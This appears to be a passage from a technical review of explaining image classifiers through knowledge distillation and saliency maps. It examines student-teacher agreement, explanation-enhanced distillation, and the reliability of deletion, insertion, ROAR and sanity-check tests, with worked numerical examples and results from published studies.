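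Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a repair worked. Suppose flies on flowers make up 1% of the test photographs, and retraining cuts the error rate on them from 40% to 10%. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.3 points, and a slight loss elsewhere could cancel it. Luo and colleagues' gains were small, but they could have been larger in particular groups, which were not reported separately. For the classifier that failed on empty plates, the right test would use a few hundred new photographs of empty plates, and enough ordinary photographs to check that it hasn't become worse at everything else.

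## Does a student that copies the predictions also copy the reasons?

Edited and generated images test the teacher directly, but a student explains the teacher only if it produces the same outputs for the same reasons. Students often fail to match even the outputs, including when they are large neural networks that nobody could interpret.

### Measuring agreement

Top-label agreement is the share of images for which the student and the teacher have the same most probable class. For $n$ images, with $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, it is

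$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_c\, p_c(x_i) = \arg\max_c\, q_c(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. A student can be exactly as accurate as its teacher and still disagree with it often, as in these invented results for 100 images:

| Teacher | Student | Images | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Yes |
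| Right | Wrong | 10 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 9 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 6 | No |

The teacher and student are both 75% accurate, but they agree on only 74 of 100 images. The student repeats only 9 of the teacher's 25 mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to why the teacher fails. Anyone who uses a student for diagnosis should measure agreement on the teacher's mistakes separately.

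Unlike the average KL divergence, top-label agreement ignores how confident the models are. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 while the student's are 0.49 and 0.51. The labels differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 and the student's are 0.55 and 0.45, the labels agree, but the student is a much worse copy than the first, with a divergence of 0.50.

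Agreement also needs a baseline, because accurate classifiers agree on many images without copying each other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out that a classifier with 95% accuracy and one with 75% must agree on at least 70% of images. As a control, they trained a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

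Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison on ImageNet in *Good Teachers Explain*. A small network trained only on the true labels agreed with a larger one on 76.8% of the test images. The same kind of small network, distilled from the larger one, agreed with it on 81.2%. Reporting only the 81.2% would greatly overstate how well the copying worked, because distillation raised agreement by just 4.4 percentage points.

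### Students that could have matched their teachers exactly

Stanton and colleagues wanted to know why agreement is so low. In many of their experiments the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have copied the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. They also left the true labels out of the loss.

Copying worked well on an easy task. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, which made it about 85% accurate. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on all 60,000 MNIST training images plus up to 697,932 images from a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of the test digits.

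Copying the teacher's predictions worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-100, agreement on test images stayed below 80% for a 56-layer network, even after the researchers enlarged the training set with images from a GAN. On ImageNet, a teacher with 74.8% accuracy produced a student with 75.3% accuracy, but the two agreed on only 85.5% of the test images. These three figures imply that the student gave a different label for between about 30% and 58% of the images the teacher got wrong.

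Too little capacity can't be the main cause of the disagreement when the student and teacher are the same size. Making the student much deeper than each of the networks it copied raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points. Stanton and colleagues therefore looked at the training images and the optimisation.

More varied images helped a little. With a teacher that averaged five networks, ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 4. Blending pairs of images, the best alternative, gave 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs made the student worse. In another experiment, the teacher trained on half of the data and the student trained on either the same half or the other half. The student trained on the other half agreed with the teacher more often but was less accurate.

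The larger problem was that students did not fully match their teachers even on the images they trained on. A 20-layer student reached 79% agreement on its own training images after 300 epochs, and 83.3% after 5,000. To find out whether gradient descent was failing to reach a solution that existed, Stanton and colleagues started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

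$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement. A good solution therefore existed, but training found it only from a starting point that requires the teacher's trained weights. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference (77.1% agreement on test images, compared with 77.2% from random weights).

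*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) qualifies Stanton and colleagues' finding that closer copies aren't always more accurate. Its experiments, which included much smaller training sets, showed a strong positive correlation between student-teacher agreement and the improvement from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%.

The optimisation problem should not affect a linear student like DeepVID's. For a fixed set of neighbours, its distillation loss has no poor local minima, so gradient descent will approach the best linear fit if it runs long enough. But a linear student has far less capacity than the networks in these experiments, and it usually can't match the teacher everywhere. It also depends on the choice of training images at least as much as those networks do.

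### Copying a teacher that is wrong

Low agreement can go unnoticed when researchers report only the student's accuracy. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. If $t_0$ is the correct output, $t$ the teacher's and $s$ the student's, the imitation error and the true error are

$$E_{ts} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big], \qquad E_{t_0 s} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big]$$

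The gap between them depends on the teacher's own error, $E_{t_0t}$, and on whether the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth:

$$E_{t_0 s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0 t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

Suppose that the correct score for an image is 1.0 and the teacher gives it 0.6. Three students might then do the following:

| Student's score | Imitation error | True error | Gap |
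|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.005 | −0.04 |

Although the student with a score of 0.9 is the best classifier, it copies the teacher least faithfully. Its shortfall is only a quarter of the teacher's, so an analyst who studied it to find out why the teacher scored so low would be studying a much smaller problem.

Hara and Hino analysed a case in which the correct output depends on something the teacher can't represent. For example, a teacher that sees only black-and-white photographs can't use colour to judge whether fruit is ripe. They proved that making the missing factor more important doesn't change the student's training or its imitation error, but does increase the true error. The true error rises faster when the correct function is more complex. It is expected that training and imitation error stay the same, since the student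 learns only from the teacher's outputs. The proof applies to small theoretical networks with random inputs, not to image classifiers.

Hara and Hino present the result as a warning against judging a student by its imitation error before deploying it. When the student is used for explanation, however, imitation error is the relevant measure, and high accuracy is no evidence that this error is small.

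### Matching labels for different reasons

When two features always occur together, a student can match all of its teacher's predictions while relying on a different feature. The example of a ship classifier that responds to water and a student that responds to hulls is invented, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested a real case.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, whose training images always show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a model can classify them from the background alone. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that they had trained in earlier work to rely on the bird and ignore the background. They distilled it into several smaller networks using only these training images, then tested the students on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

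Four types of student agreed with the teacher on 55.5% to 59.0% of these swapped images. Random guessing would give 50%, because there are two classes. The students were right on 20.5% to 27.5% of the images, so they were mostly classifying the images by background. An analyst who used one of these students to explain the teacher would have concluded that the teacher relies on water, which is roughly the opposite of what its developers trained it to do.

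If the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same images, though, the teacher labelled at most 65% of the swapped images correctly, so it probably still used the background as well as the bird.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its labels about which feature it uses. For example, a teacher that uses the bird might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 for a training picture with a large, clear waterbird and a narrow strip of water, but 0.70 for one with a small, blurred waterbird on a wide lake. A student that uses the water would label both correctly but be more confident about the second. This mismatch increases the KL divergence, while top-label agreement remains 100%. This may partly explain why longer training, which gives the student time to fit such small differences, improved agreement on the swapped images.

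### Training the student to match explanations

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' own method, explanation-enhanced distillation, addresses the problem by adding the teacher's saliency maps to the training targets. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(E_T(x),\, E_S(x)\big)\Big)$$

$L_{\text{KD}}$ is the usual distillation loss. $E_T(x)$ and $E_S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts. If the two maps have the same pattern, their cosine is 1 and the added term is zero, even if the maps differ in overall strength. The maps come from Grad-CAM or, for B-cos networks, from the networks' built-in explanations.

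On the swapped birds, the extra term raised agreement to between 64.4% and 68.7%. On ImageNet, it helped most when the student had few images to learn from. These are the levels of agreement for a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student:

| Student's training | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 24.8% | 50.2% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary distillation | 55.5% | 71.9% | 81.2% |
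| With Grad-CAM maps as well | 61.7% | 73.2% | 81.6% |

This pattern makes sense because a map rules out some of the ways a student could fit a small set of images, and a large set already rules out many of them. Even with all the images, though, the student disagreed with its teacher on more than 18% of the test set, so matching the maps hardly helps with the optimisation problem.

Another experiment shows how little ordinary distillation may pass on. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took two teachers that were almost equally good at recognising objects in photographs (with F1 scores of 72.5 and 72.8, out of 100) but had different styles of explanation. One had learned to keep its maps inside the object's box, and the other to make its maps cover the box. They distilled both into students of the same type. The differences between the two teachers, and between their students, were as follows:

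| Property of the maps | Between the teachers | Between ordinary students | Between students that also matched maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the box | 10.7 points | 1.2 points | 10.8 points |
| Overlap of map and box | 28.4 points | 4.1 points | 20.9 points |

Ordinary distillation transferred only 11% to 14% of the difference. Some of the loss may be due to poor copying, since the ordinary students' F1 scores were 60.1 and 62.7, well below their teachers'.

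Similar maps after explanation-enhanced training are weak evidence of shared reasons, because the loss rewards that similarity. The swapped birds are a better test, because the students never trained on such images and had to label them as the teacher did, not just produce a similar map.

The method is also of limited use for a readable student. A linear student's map is its weights, or its weights multiplied by the pixels, so training the student to match the teacher's saliency map would make it partly a copy of that map, including any faults. This training would also usually require the teacher's gradients, which DeepVID doesn't need.

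### Do the maps become more similar without such training?

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a student also copies its teacher's reasons. They trained three ImageNet classifiers: a teacher, a student distilled from it, and an independent student of the same type that learned without a teacher. They then made Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 test images and counted how often the distilled student's map was closer to the teacher's than the independent student's was. If distillation had no effect, this would happen about half the time, and comparing two independent students did give a result near 50%.

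Distilled students' maps were closer to the teacher's clearly more often than that, including when the students had learned only from labels and the teacher's output probabilities. So a teacher's outputs carry some information about which parts of an image it uses. However, the count shows only which of two maps is closer, so the distilled student's map could be closer on most images and still be quite different from the teacher's.

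Ojha and colleagues ran two further experiments that don't depend on saliency maps. In one, they trained the teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, so that colour would affect its labels less. The teacher then gave the same label to a photograph and a recoloured version 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time, and a distilled student 82.1%, although the distilled student had never trained on recoloured photographs. The distilled student's figure was considerably lower when its teacher hadn't trained on them either, so it had picked up at least part of its insensitivity to colour from the teacher.

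The other experiment used adversarial examples that fooled the teacher. The same images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. There was no clear difference between the students when the adversarial examples were made for an unrelated network, or when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a convolutional network. A readable student differs from its teacher much more than these two types of network differ from each other, so it would be risky to assume that it inherits even this much of its teacher's weaknesses.

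Training a student to match the teacher's internal layers as well as its outputs may bring their heatmaps closer. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, select the parts of each layer that matter for a few chosen classes and train the student to reproduce them. They report that this student's pixel-level heatmaps preserve the teacher's strategy better than those of students trained with other methods. The method requires a student with layers, so it doesn't work for a linear model or a decision tree.

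### A good map may not be a copied map

Several other studies measure whether distillation gives the student good explanations, which is a separate question from whether it copies the teacher's reasons. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Rao and colleagues (2020) counted the "visual concepts" in a network's internal layers. They divided each image into small squares and estimated how much noise each square could take before the layer's response changed noticeably. A square counts as a concept if it tolerates much less noise than the average background square. Squares on the object should be relevant to the task, and those in the background mostly irrelevant.

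The students learned to match one of the teacher's internal layers, not its output probabilities. The table gives the average number of concepts on the object for VGG-16 in a set of bird photographs.

| Layer matched | Teacher | Student | Network trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | 34.0 | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Second | 34.6 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Third | 34.0 | 29.8 | 23.3 |

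The student's counts are closer to the teacher's, but equal counts can come from different squares. One network could be using a bird's head and the other its wings. If the bird covers 100 squares and each network relies on 30 chosen at random, they would share only about nine. Cheng and colleagues could have checked the overlap by counting the squares that appear in both networks' maps.

In their larger comparison, across seven architectures, they omit the teacher's counts and report only that students usually had more concepts on the object than networks trained from scratch. The teachers had first been trained on ImageNet, and the networks without a teacher had not, so the extra data may explain part of the students' advantage. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that a teacher helps the student learn features relevant to the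 task and discard irrelevant ones. If the teacher relied on an irrelevant feature, a student that discarded it would classify better but explain the teacher less well.

The same problem affects Czufarow and Babin's study of September 2026. They scored students' heatmaps by how much of the highlighted area fell inside hand-drawn outlines of the object, and compared the scores with those of undistilled networks. With a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's part of the loss, the share of the strongest pixels that fell on the object was 26.8% lower than for an undistilled ResNet-34. With a weight of 0.1, the coarse Grad-CAM maps were slightly better than the undistilled network's, but the finer Guided Grad-CAM maps had less of their total intensity on the object in every setting they tried.

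Czufarow and Babin conclude that relying heavily on the teacher harms interpretability. But if a teacher recognises ships by the water, a faithful student should highlight the water too, and would get a low score. A lower score could therefore mean that the student copied the teacher poorly, or that it accurately copied the teacher's reliance on the wrong features. Only a comparison with the teacher's own maps could show which.

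The experiments with different architectures are more informative. The ResNet-34 student's scores were nearly the same whether its teacher was a deeper ResNet, an EfficientNet (another convolutional network) or a vision transformer. Unless the three teachers had very similar maps, this suggests that the student's maps depended little on which teacher it had. The students started from weights trained on ImageNet and had only 15 epochs of distillation, so they may have largely kept their original features.

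In medical studies, a comparison between teacher and student can easily look stronger than it is. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification* (2025) compares teacher and student heatmaps on tissue samples and chest X-rays and finds that they highlight similar areas. Using the same kind of heatmap for both makes the comparison fairer, but the similarity is judged by eye. A network trained without a teacher might well focus on the same part of the lung too, because that is where the disease is.

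*A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distils a 121-layer network into one with five convolutional layers to classify medical images for brain tumours, eye diseases and Alzheimer's disease. It shows the student's average response at each layer next to maps of the teacher made with Grad-CAM and SHAP, which assigns each part of the input a contribution to the prediction. These are different kinds of picture from different networks, so neither similarities nor differences between them are easy to interpret.

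The study also reports a "fidelity score", which is the model's confidence on a slightly altered image divided by its confidence on the original. It does not measure whether the student and teacher behave alike. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the student and teacher agree either, but their accuracies on eye diseases, 98.4% for the teacher and 93.5% for the best student, imply that the two models' predictions differed on between 4.9% and 8.1% of the test images.

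The loss has a more basic problem. As printed in the paper, the term that should make the student match the teacher compares the teacher's output with the true label. It doesn't contain the student's output, so it can't influence the student's weights. If the program follows the formula, the student learned only from the labels, and its pictures explain an independent five-layer network rather than the teacher. Checking whether the student agreed with the teacher more than a network trained without the teacher did would probably have exposed this immediately.

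### Agreement on fresh neighbours

A local student needs the same checks on a smaller scale. Its training loss may be uninformative. DeepVID's student for MNIST has more parameters per class than neighbours to fit, so unless some neighbours are exact combinations of others, it could eventually match any scores on those images, even random ones.

The program should therefore generate more neighbours, keep them out of training, and report agreement and KL divergence on these held-out neighbours. Results on the training images can be misleading. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students trained with ordinary crops and flips agreed almost perfectly with the teacher on the training images but much less on the test images. Students trained on the most heavily altered images had the lowest training agreement, as low as 60%, but did better on the test images than some students with higher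 training agreement.

New images can show whether the student copied the teacher's reasons only if they combine features in new ways. DeepVID's default formula places all the neighbours on one line in the latent space, so a new image from that line is almost identical to two the student has already seen. In the simplified morph from a 4 to a 9, the student that gave half the credit to the tail would match the teacher on any number of new images from the morph. The new neighbours should therefore vary the latent dimensions independently, for the same reason that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues needed images of waterbirds on land.

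The test set doesn't need to be large. With 500 independently drawn neighbours and 95% agreement, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, and for digits the extra images take a fraction of a second to make.

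## Do the highlighted pixels matter to the original classifier?

A student can agree with its teacher on new neighbours and still highlight pixels that don't affect the teacher's output. Researchers can check this directly by altering the highlighted pixels in the original image and running the teacher again. DeepVID did this on handwritten digits, and Hua and colleagues did it for re-label distillation on ImageNet photographs. Both got good results, but the scores depend heavily on what replaces the altered pixels and which comparisons the researchers include.

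### Deleting and restoring pixels

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the two standard tests, deletion and insertion, their usual form. Until then, many researchers had judged saliency maps by how well they matched boxes that people drew around objects, which penalises a correct map when the classifier relies on the background. The paper also introduced a saliency method, RISE, which runs the teacher on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the teacher's confidence on that copy.

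The deletion test sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and records the teacher's probability $p_k$ for the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{p_k + p_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose removing pixels in four equal steps lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The averages of neighbouring values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.075 and 0.025, which sum to 0.9, so the area is 0.9 / 4, or 0.225. A worse map might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.525. A smaller area is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall early.

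The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas could make the classifier predict a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### DeepVID's curves

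The DeepVID patent, *Method, system, and computer program product for local approximation*, describes a deletion test on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The inventors removed one pixel at a time, recorded the teacher's probability for the true label, and averaged the 10,000 curves for each method. They compared DeepVID with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and with sensitivity analysis, which ranks pixels by the size of the teacher's gradient. Of the three averaged curves, DeepVID's fell fastest over the first 200 removals. The inventors give less weight to later removals because the image has changed so much by then.

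The patent shows LIME's maps for ten digits next to those of the other methods but doesn't mention a LIME curve. LIME would probably have been easy to beat. In the MNIST deletion test in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), where lower is better, LIME scored 0.388 and RISE scored 0.120.

This test is better evidence than a few attractive maps because it runs the original classifier and averages over the whole test set, which rules out hand-picked examples. The patent doesn't state what value replaces the removed pixels, but if the program blackens them, DeepVID has an advantage on MNIST. A typical digit has ink in only about 150 of its 784 pixels, and blackening any of the others changes nothing. DeepVID's contribution maps multiply the student's weights by the pixel values, so the pixels they rank highest all contain ink. Gradients can also be large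 in the black background, and Grad-CAM++ marks coarse regions that include some background.

A useful control would be to remove the inked pixels in random order. This would erase the whole digit in about 150 steps without using a student or the teacher. But ranking ink first may give only a modest advantage. In the 2021 survey, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.135. DeepLIFT, which for some networks amounts to multiplying gradients by pixels, scored 0.120.

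The test also provides little evidence about the teacher's mistakes, which DeepVID is supposed to diagnose. Only about 143 of the 10,000 curves come from digits that the teacher misclassifies. For a 4 that the teacher classifies as a 9, a more useful test would be to remove the pixels that the map marks as evidence for 9 and see whether the teacher's probability for 9 falls.

### Re-label distillation on ImageNet

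Hua and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet's validation images with two teachers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The table includes FGVis, another method whose maps have pixel-level detail.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-label distillation | 0.0627 | 0.0513 | 0.7190 | 0.7981 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
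| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |

Re-label distillation is best in three columns. RISE is slightly ahead for insertion on ResNet-50, although the text of the paper places this gap on VGG16. Hua and colleagues took the baseline scores from the RISE paper instead of running those methods again, so differences in software or in the networks' weights could explain part of the gaps. They also swapped Grad-CAM's deletion scores with those of another method. (The table gives the original figures.)

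Re-label distillation's insertion score on VGG16 is odd. It is much higher than its score on ResNet-50, the better classifier, while all the other methods with insertion scores did worse on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. The score is the average probability of the class over the whole test, so 0.7981 means an average of about 80%, including the steps where the image was almost completely blurred. That is high enough to justify running all the methods again in the same program.

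The maps do surprisingly well, given that 1,000 training images can't determine the student's 150,528 weights per class. Gradient descent may find good weights anyway, but the deletion test may also favor finely detailed maps whether or not they highlight the pixels that matter. The two methods with pixel-level maps score between 0.05 and 0.07, while the coarser methods score about 0.10 or more. Petsiuk and colleagues made RISE's masks smooth because masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial change. Deleting pixels in the order given by a detailed map scatters black dots over the photograph, and these may disrupt the teacher's prediction wherever they fall.

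Scoring a random order of pixels would show how much of the result comes from the dots. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) includes this control for classifiers of defects on silicon wafers. Heatmaps for one convolutional network had a deletion score of 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for a random order. For a small vision transformer, the heatmaps scored 0.221 and a random order 0.480, so those heatmaps contained information about the classifier.

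### What replaces a removed pixel?

Deletion has the same weakness as LIME's grey patches: the teacher may react to the damage instead of the missing content. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

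Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial task with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. The original model's accuracy still fell quite quickly, so a completely wrong ranking would have scored well on a deletion test.

The replacement value also affects which method looks best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed substantially depending on whether removed pixels were replaced with noise, constant colours, local averages or other values. They proved that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives the best pixel ranking if removed pixels become zero, but plain gradients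 are best if the test adds random noise instead.

Suppose a linear model has two pixels, A with a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and B with a brightness of 0.2 and a weight of 5. Blackening A lowers the score by 1.8 and blackening B lowers it by 1.0, so A ranks first. But dimming each pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks first. Both rankings describe the model correctly. This matters for DeepVID's test because DeepVID's contribution map shows each pixel's brightness times its weight, while sensitivity analysis shows the gradient. Blackening the pixels would favour DeepVID's type of map even if both maps came from the same linear model.

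Medical images show the same dependence on the replacement. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. These are some of the scores:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
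| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, was slightly worse. When the transformer ignored the removed patches completely, every method was clearly better than random. This improvement is a stronger result than the change in the methods' ranking, which Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, because the two best methods are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. A poor deletion score may therefore be due to how the removed patches were replaced rather than to the map.

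Patches can't be left out of the input to convolutional networks such as DeepVID's LeNet, so their pixels have to be replaced. Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without making the image unrealistic, and found that no existing one, including inpainting, did both well. They propose filling the pixels from an artificial image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer gives no response to it. This improves the trade-off, but each network needs its own artificial image.

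A generative model can also remove a feature. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher, 2024) removes information about a feature such as shape, volume or texture while keeping the images close to the real data, and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. This method would suit DeepVID fairly well because DeepVID already has a VAE. For example, setting the slant of every digit to the same value would test whether the teacher depends on slant. It wouldn't test individual pixels, though, and the result would depend on whether the VAE can change slant without changing anything else.

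### When deletion and insertion disagree

Deletion and insertion can favour different maps even when every altered image is realistic. Suppose a teacher's score for "fire engine" rises by 0.6 if the image shows at least one of two wheels, and by 0.4 if it shows a ladder. One map highlights the front wheel and another highlights the ladder.

| Highlighted part | Score with only this part visible | Score with only this part hidden |
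|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ladder | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Insertion favours the wheel because it raises the score more on its own than the ladder does. Deletion favours the ladder because the rear wheel makes up for the loss of the front one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that several common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders in this way. The paper argues that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons matter, so researchers should choose a measure to suit what the explanation claims and how people will use it.

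The better test for an analyst depends on the planned repair. If the classifier labels flies on flowers as "bee", insertion shows whether a flower alone is enough to produce that label, and deletion shows whether hiding the flower would have prevented the mistake. A map could do well on one test and badly on the other, so a single combined score would hide that difference.

Some disagreements also come from how the tests work. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, which may explain why RISE's smooth maps do well on insertion. The paper favors deletion because that test starts near the original image, while its version of insertion starts from a black one. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from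 highly unrealistic images, so the test mostly rewarded maps that quickly made the image look normal again.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises rankings directly for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if the areas measure what the user cares about. But a good score on a measure the method optimises is not independent evidence for the method, so the maps need a different test.

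### Testing the student's numbers

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, but a linear student also predicts how much each change will affect the score. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, tests these predictions:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the amount subtracted from each pixel, $\phi$ is the list of importance values, and $s$ is the teacher's score. The first term is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop.

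In the simplified morph from a 4 to a 9, the teacher's score was $8A - 4$ and the student's was $4A + 4B - 4$. At the end of the morph, both pixels are 1. If only $A$ then goes to 0, the student predicts a drop of 4, but the teacher's score drops by 8. If only $B$ goes to 0, the student also predicts a drop of 4, but the teacher's score doesn't change. The squared error is 16 in each case. If both pixels go to 0 together, the predicted and actual drops are both 8. Averaged over these three changes, the infidelity is about 10.7, even though the student's score matched the teacher's throughout the morph.

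As with agreement, the test has to change the pixels separately, because only darkening them together would give an infidelity of zero. For a linear student, infidelity is arguably more suitable than deletion because it checks whether the weights predict how the classifier's output changes. Neither the DeepVID patent nor Hua and colleagues report it.

### Retraining without the pixels

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unrealistic images with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the result, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blank pixels, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained information needed for the task.

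The ROAR experiments used photographs of birds, food and ImageNet objects, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average gradients along a path from a black image to the original) and guided backpropagation (which ignores negative signals) ranked pixels no better than a random order, and usually worse. These methods had looked effective when the networks were not retrained. Averaging the squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, or taking the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better than random.

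ROAR has a serious limitation for diagnosis because it tests a new network instead of the original teacher. Suppose the teacher recognises ships only by the water, and a map correctly highlights the water. After ROAR removes the water, the new network can learn to recognise hulls, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide the effect of removal, and recommend testing many levels of removal to find the point where accuracy drops. That point shows when the redundant information runs out, but not which part of it the teacher used.

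The new network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) identifies as an additional cue. This could be a particular problem with digits. If a map ranks all the strokes highest and ROAR fills them with an average grey, the grey area has the shape of the digit, and the new network can use that shape to identify it.

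Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a third problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet one form of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. With a random half of the pixels removed from bird photographs, a retrained network was still 71.0% accurate, but accuracy fell to 28.2% when the removed half was a single random rectangle in each photograph.

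ROAR tends to favour blurry maps, probably because a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a large hole. Deletion tends to favour sharp maps, probably because scattered missing pixels may badly confuse a network that hasn't seen them before. Re-label distillation's detailed maps could well lose their lead in a ROAR test. Blurring every method's maps equally before comparing them would reduce the effect of sharpness in both tests.

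### Replacing the teacher with an untrained network

A map that explains a teacher should change when the teacher changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or progressively from the last layer to the first. In another test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

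Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can look like a sensible explanation even though it doesn't use a classifier. Czufarow and Babin used Guided Grad-CAM for the finer of their two kinds of heatmap, so the results from those heatmaps are doubtful.

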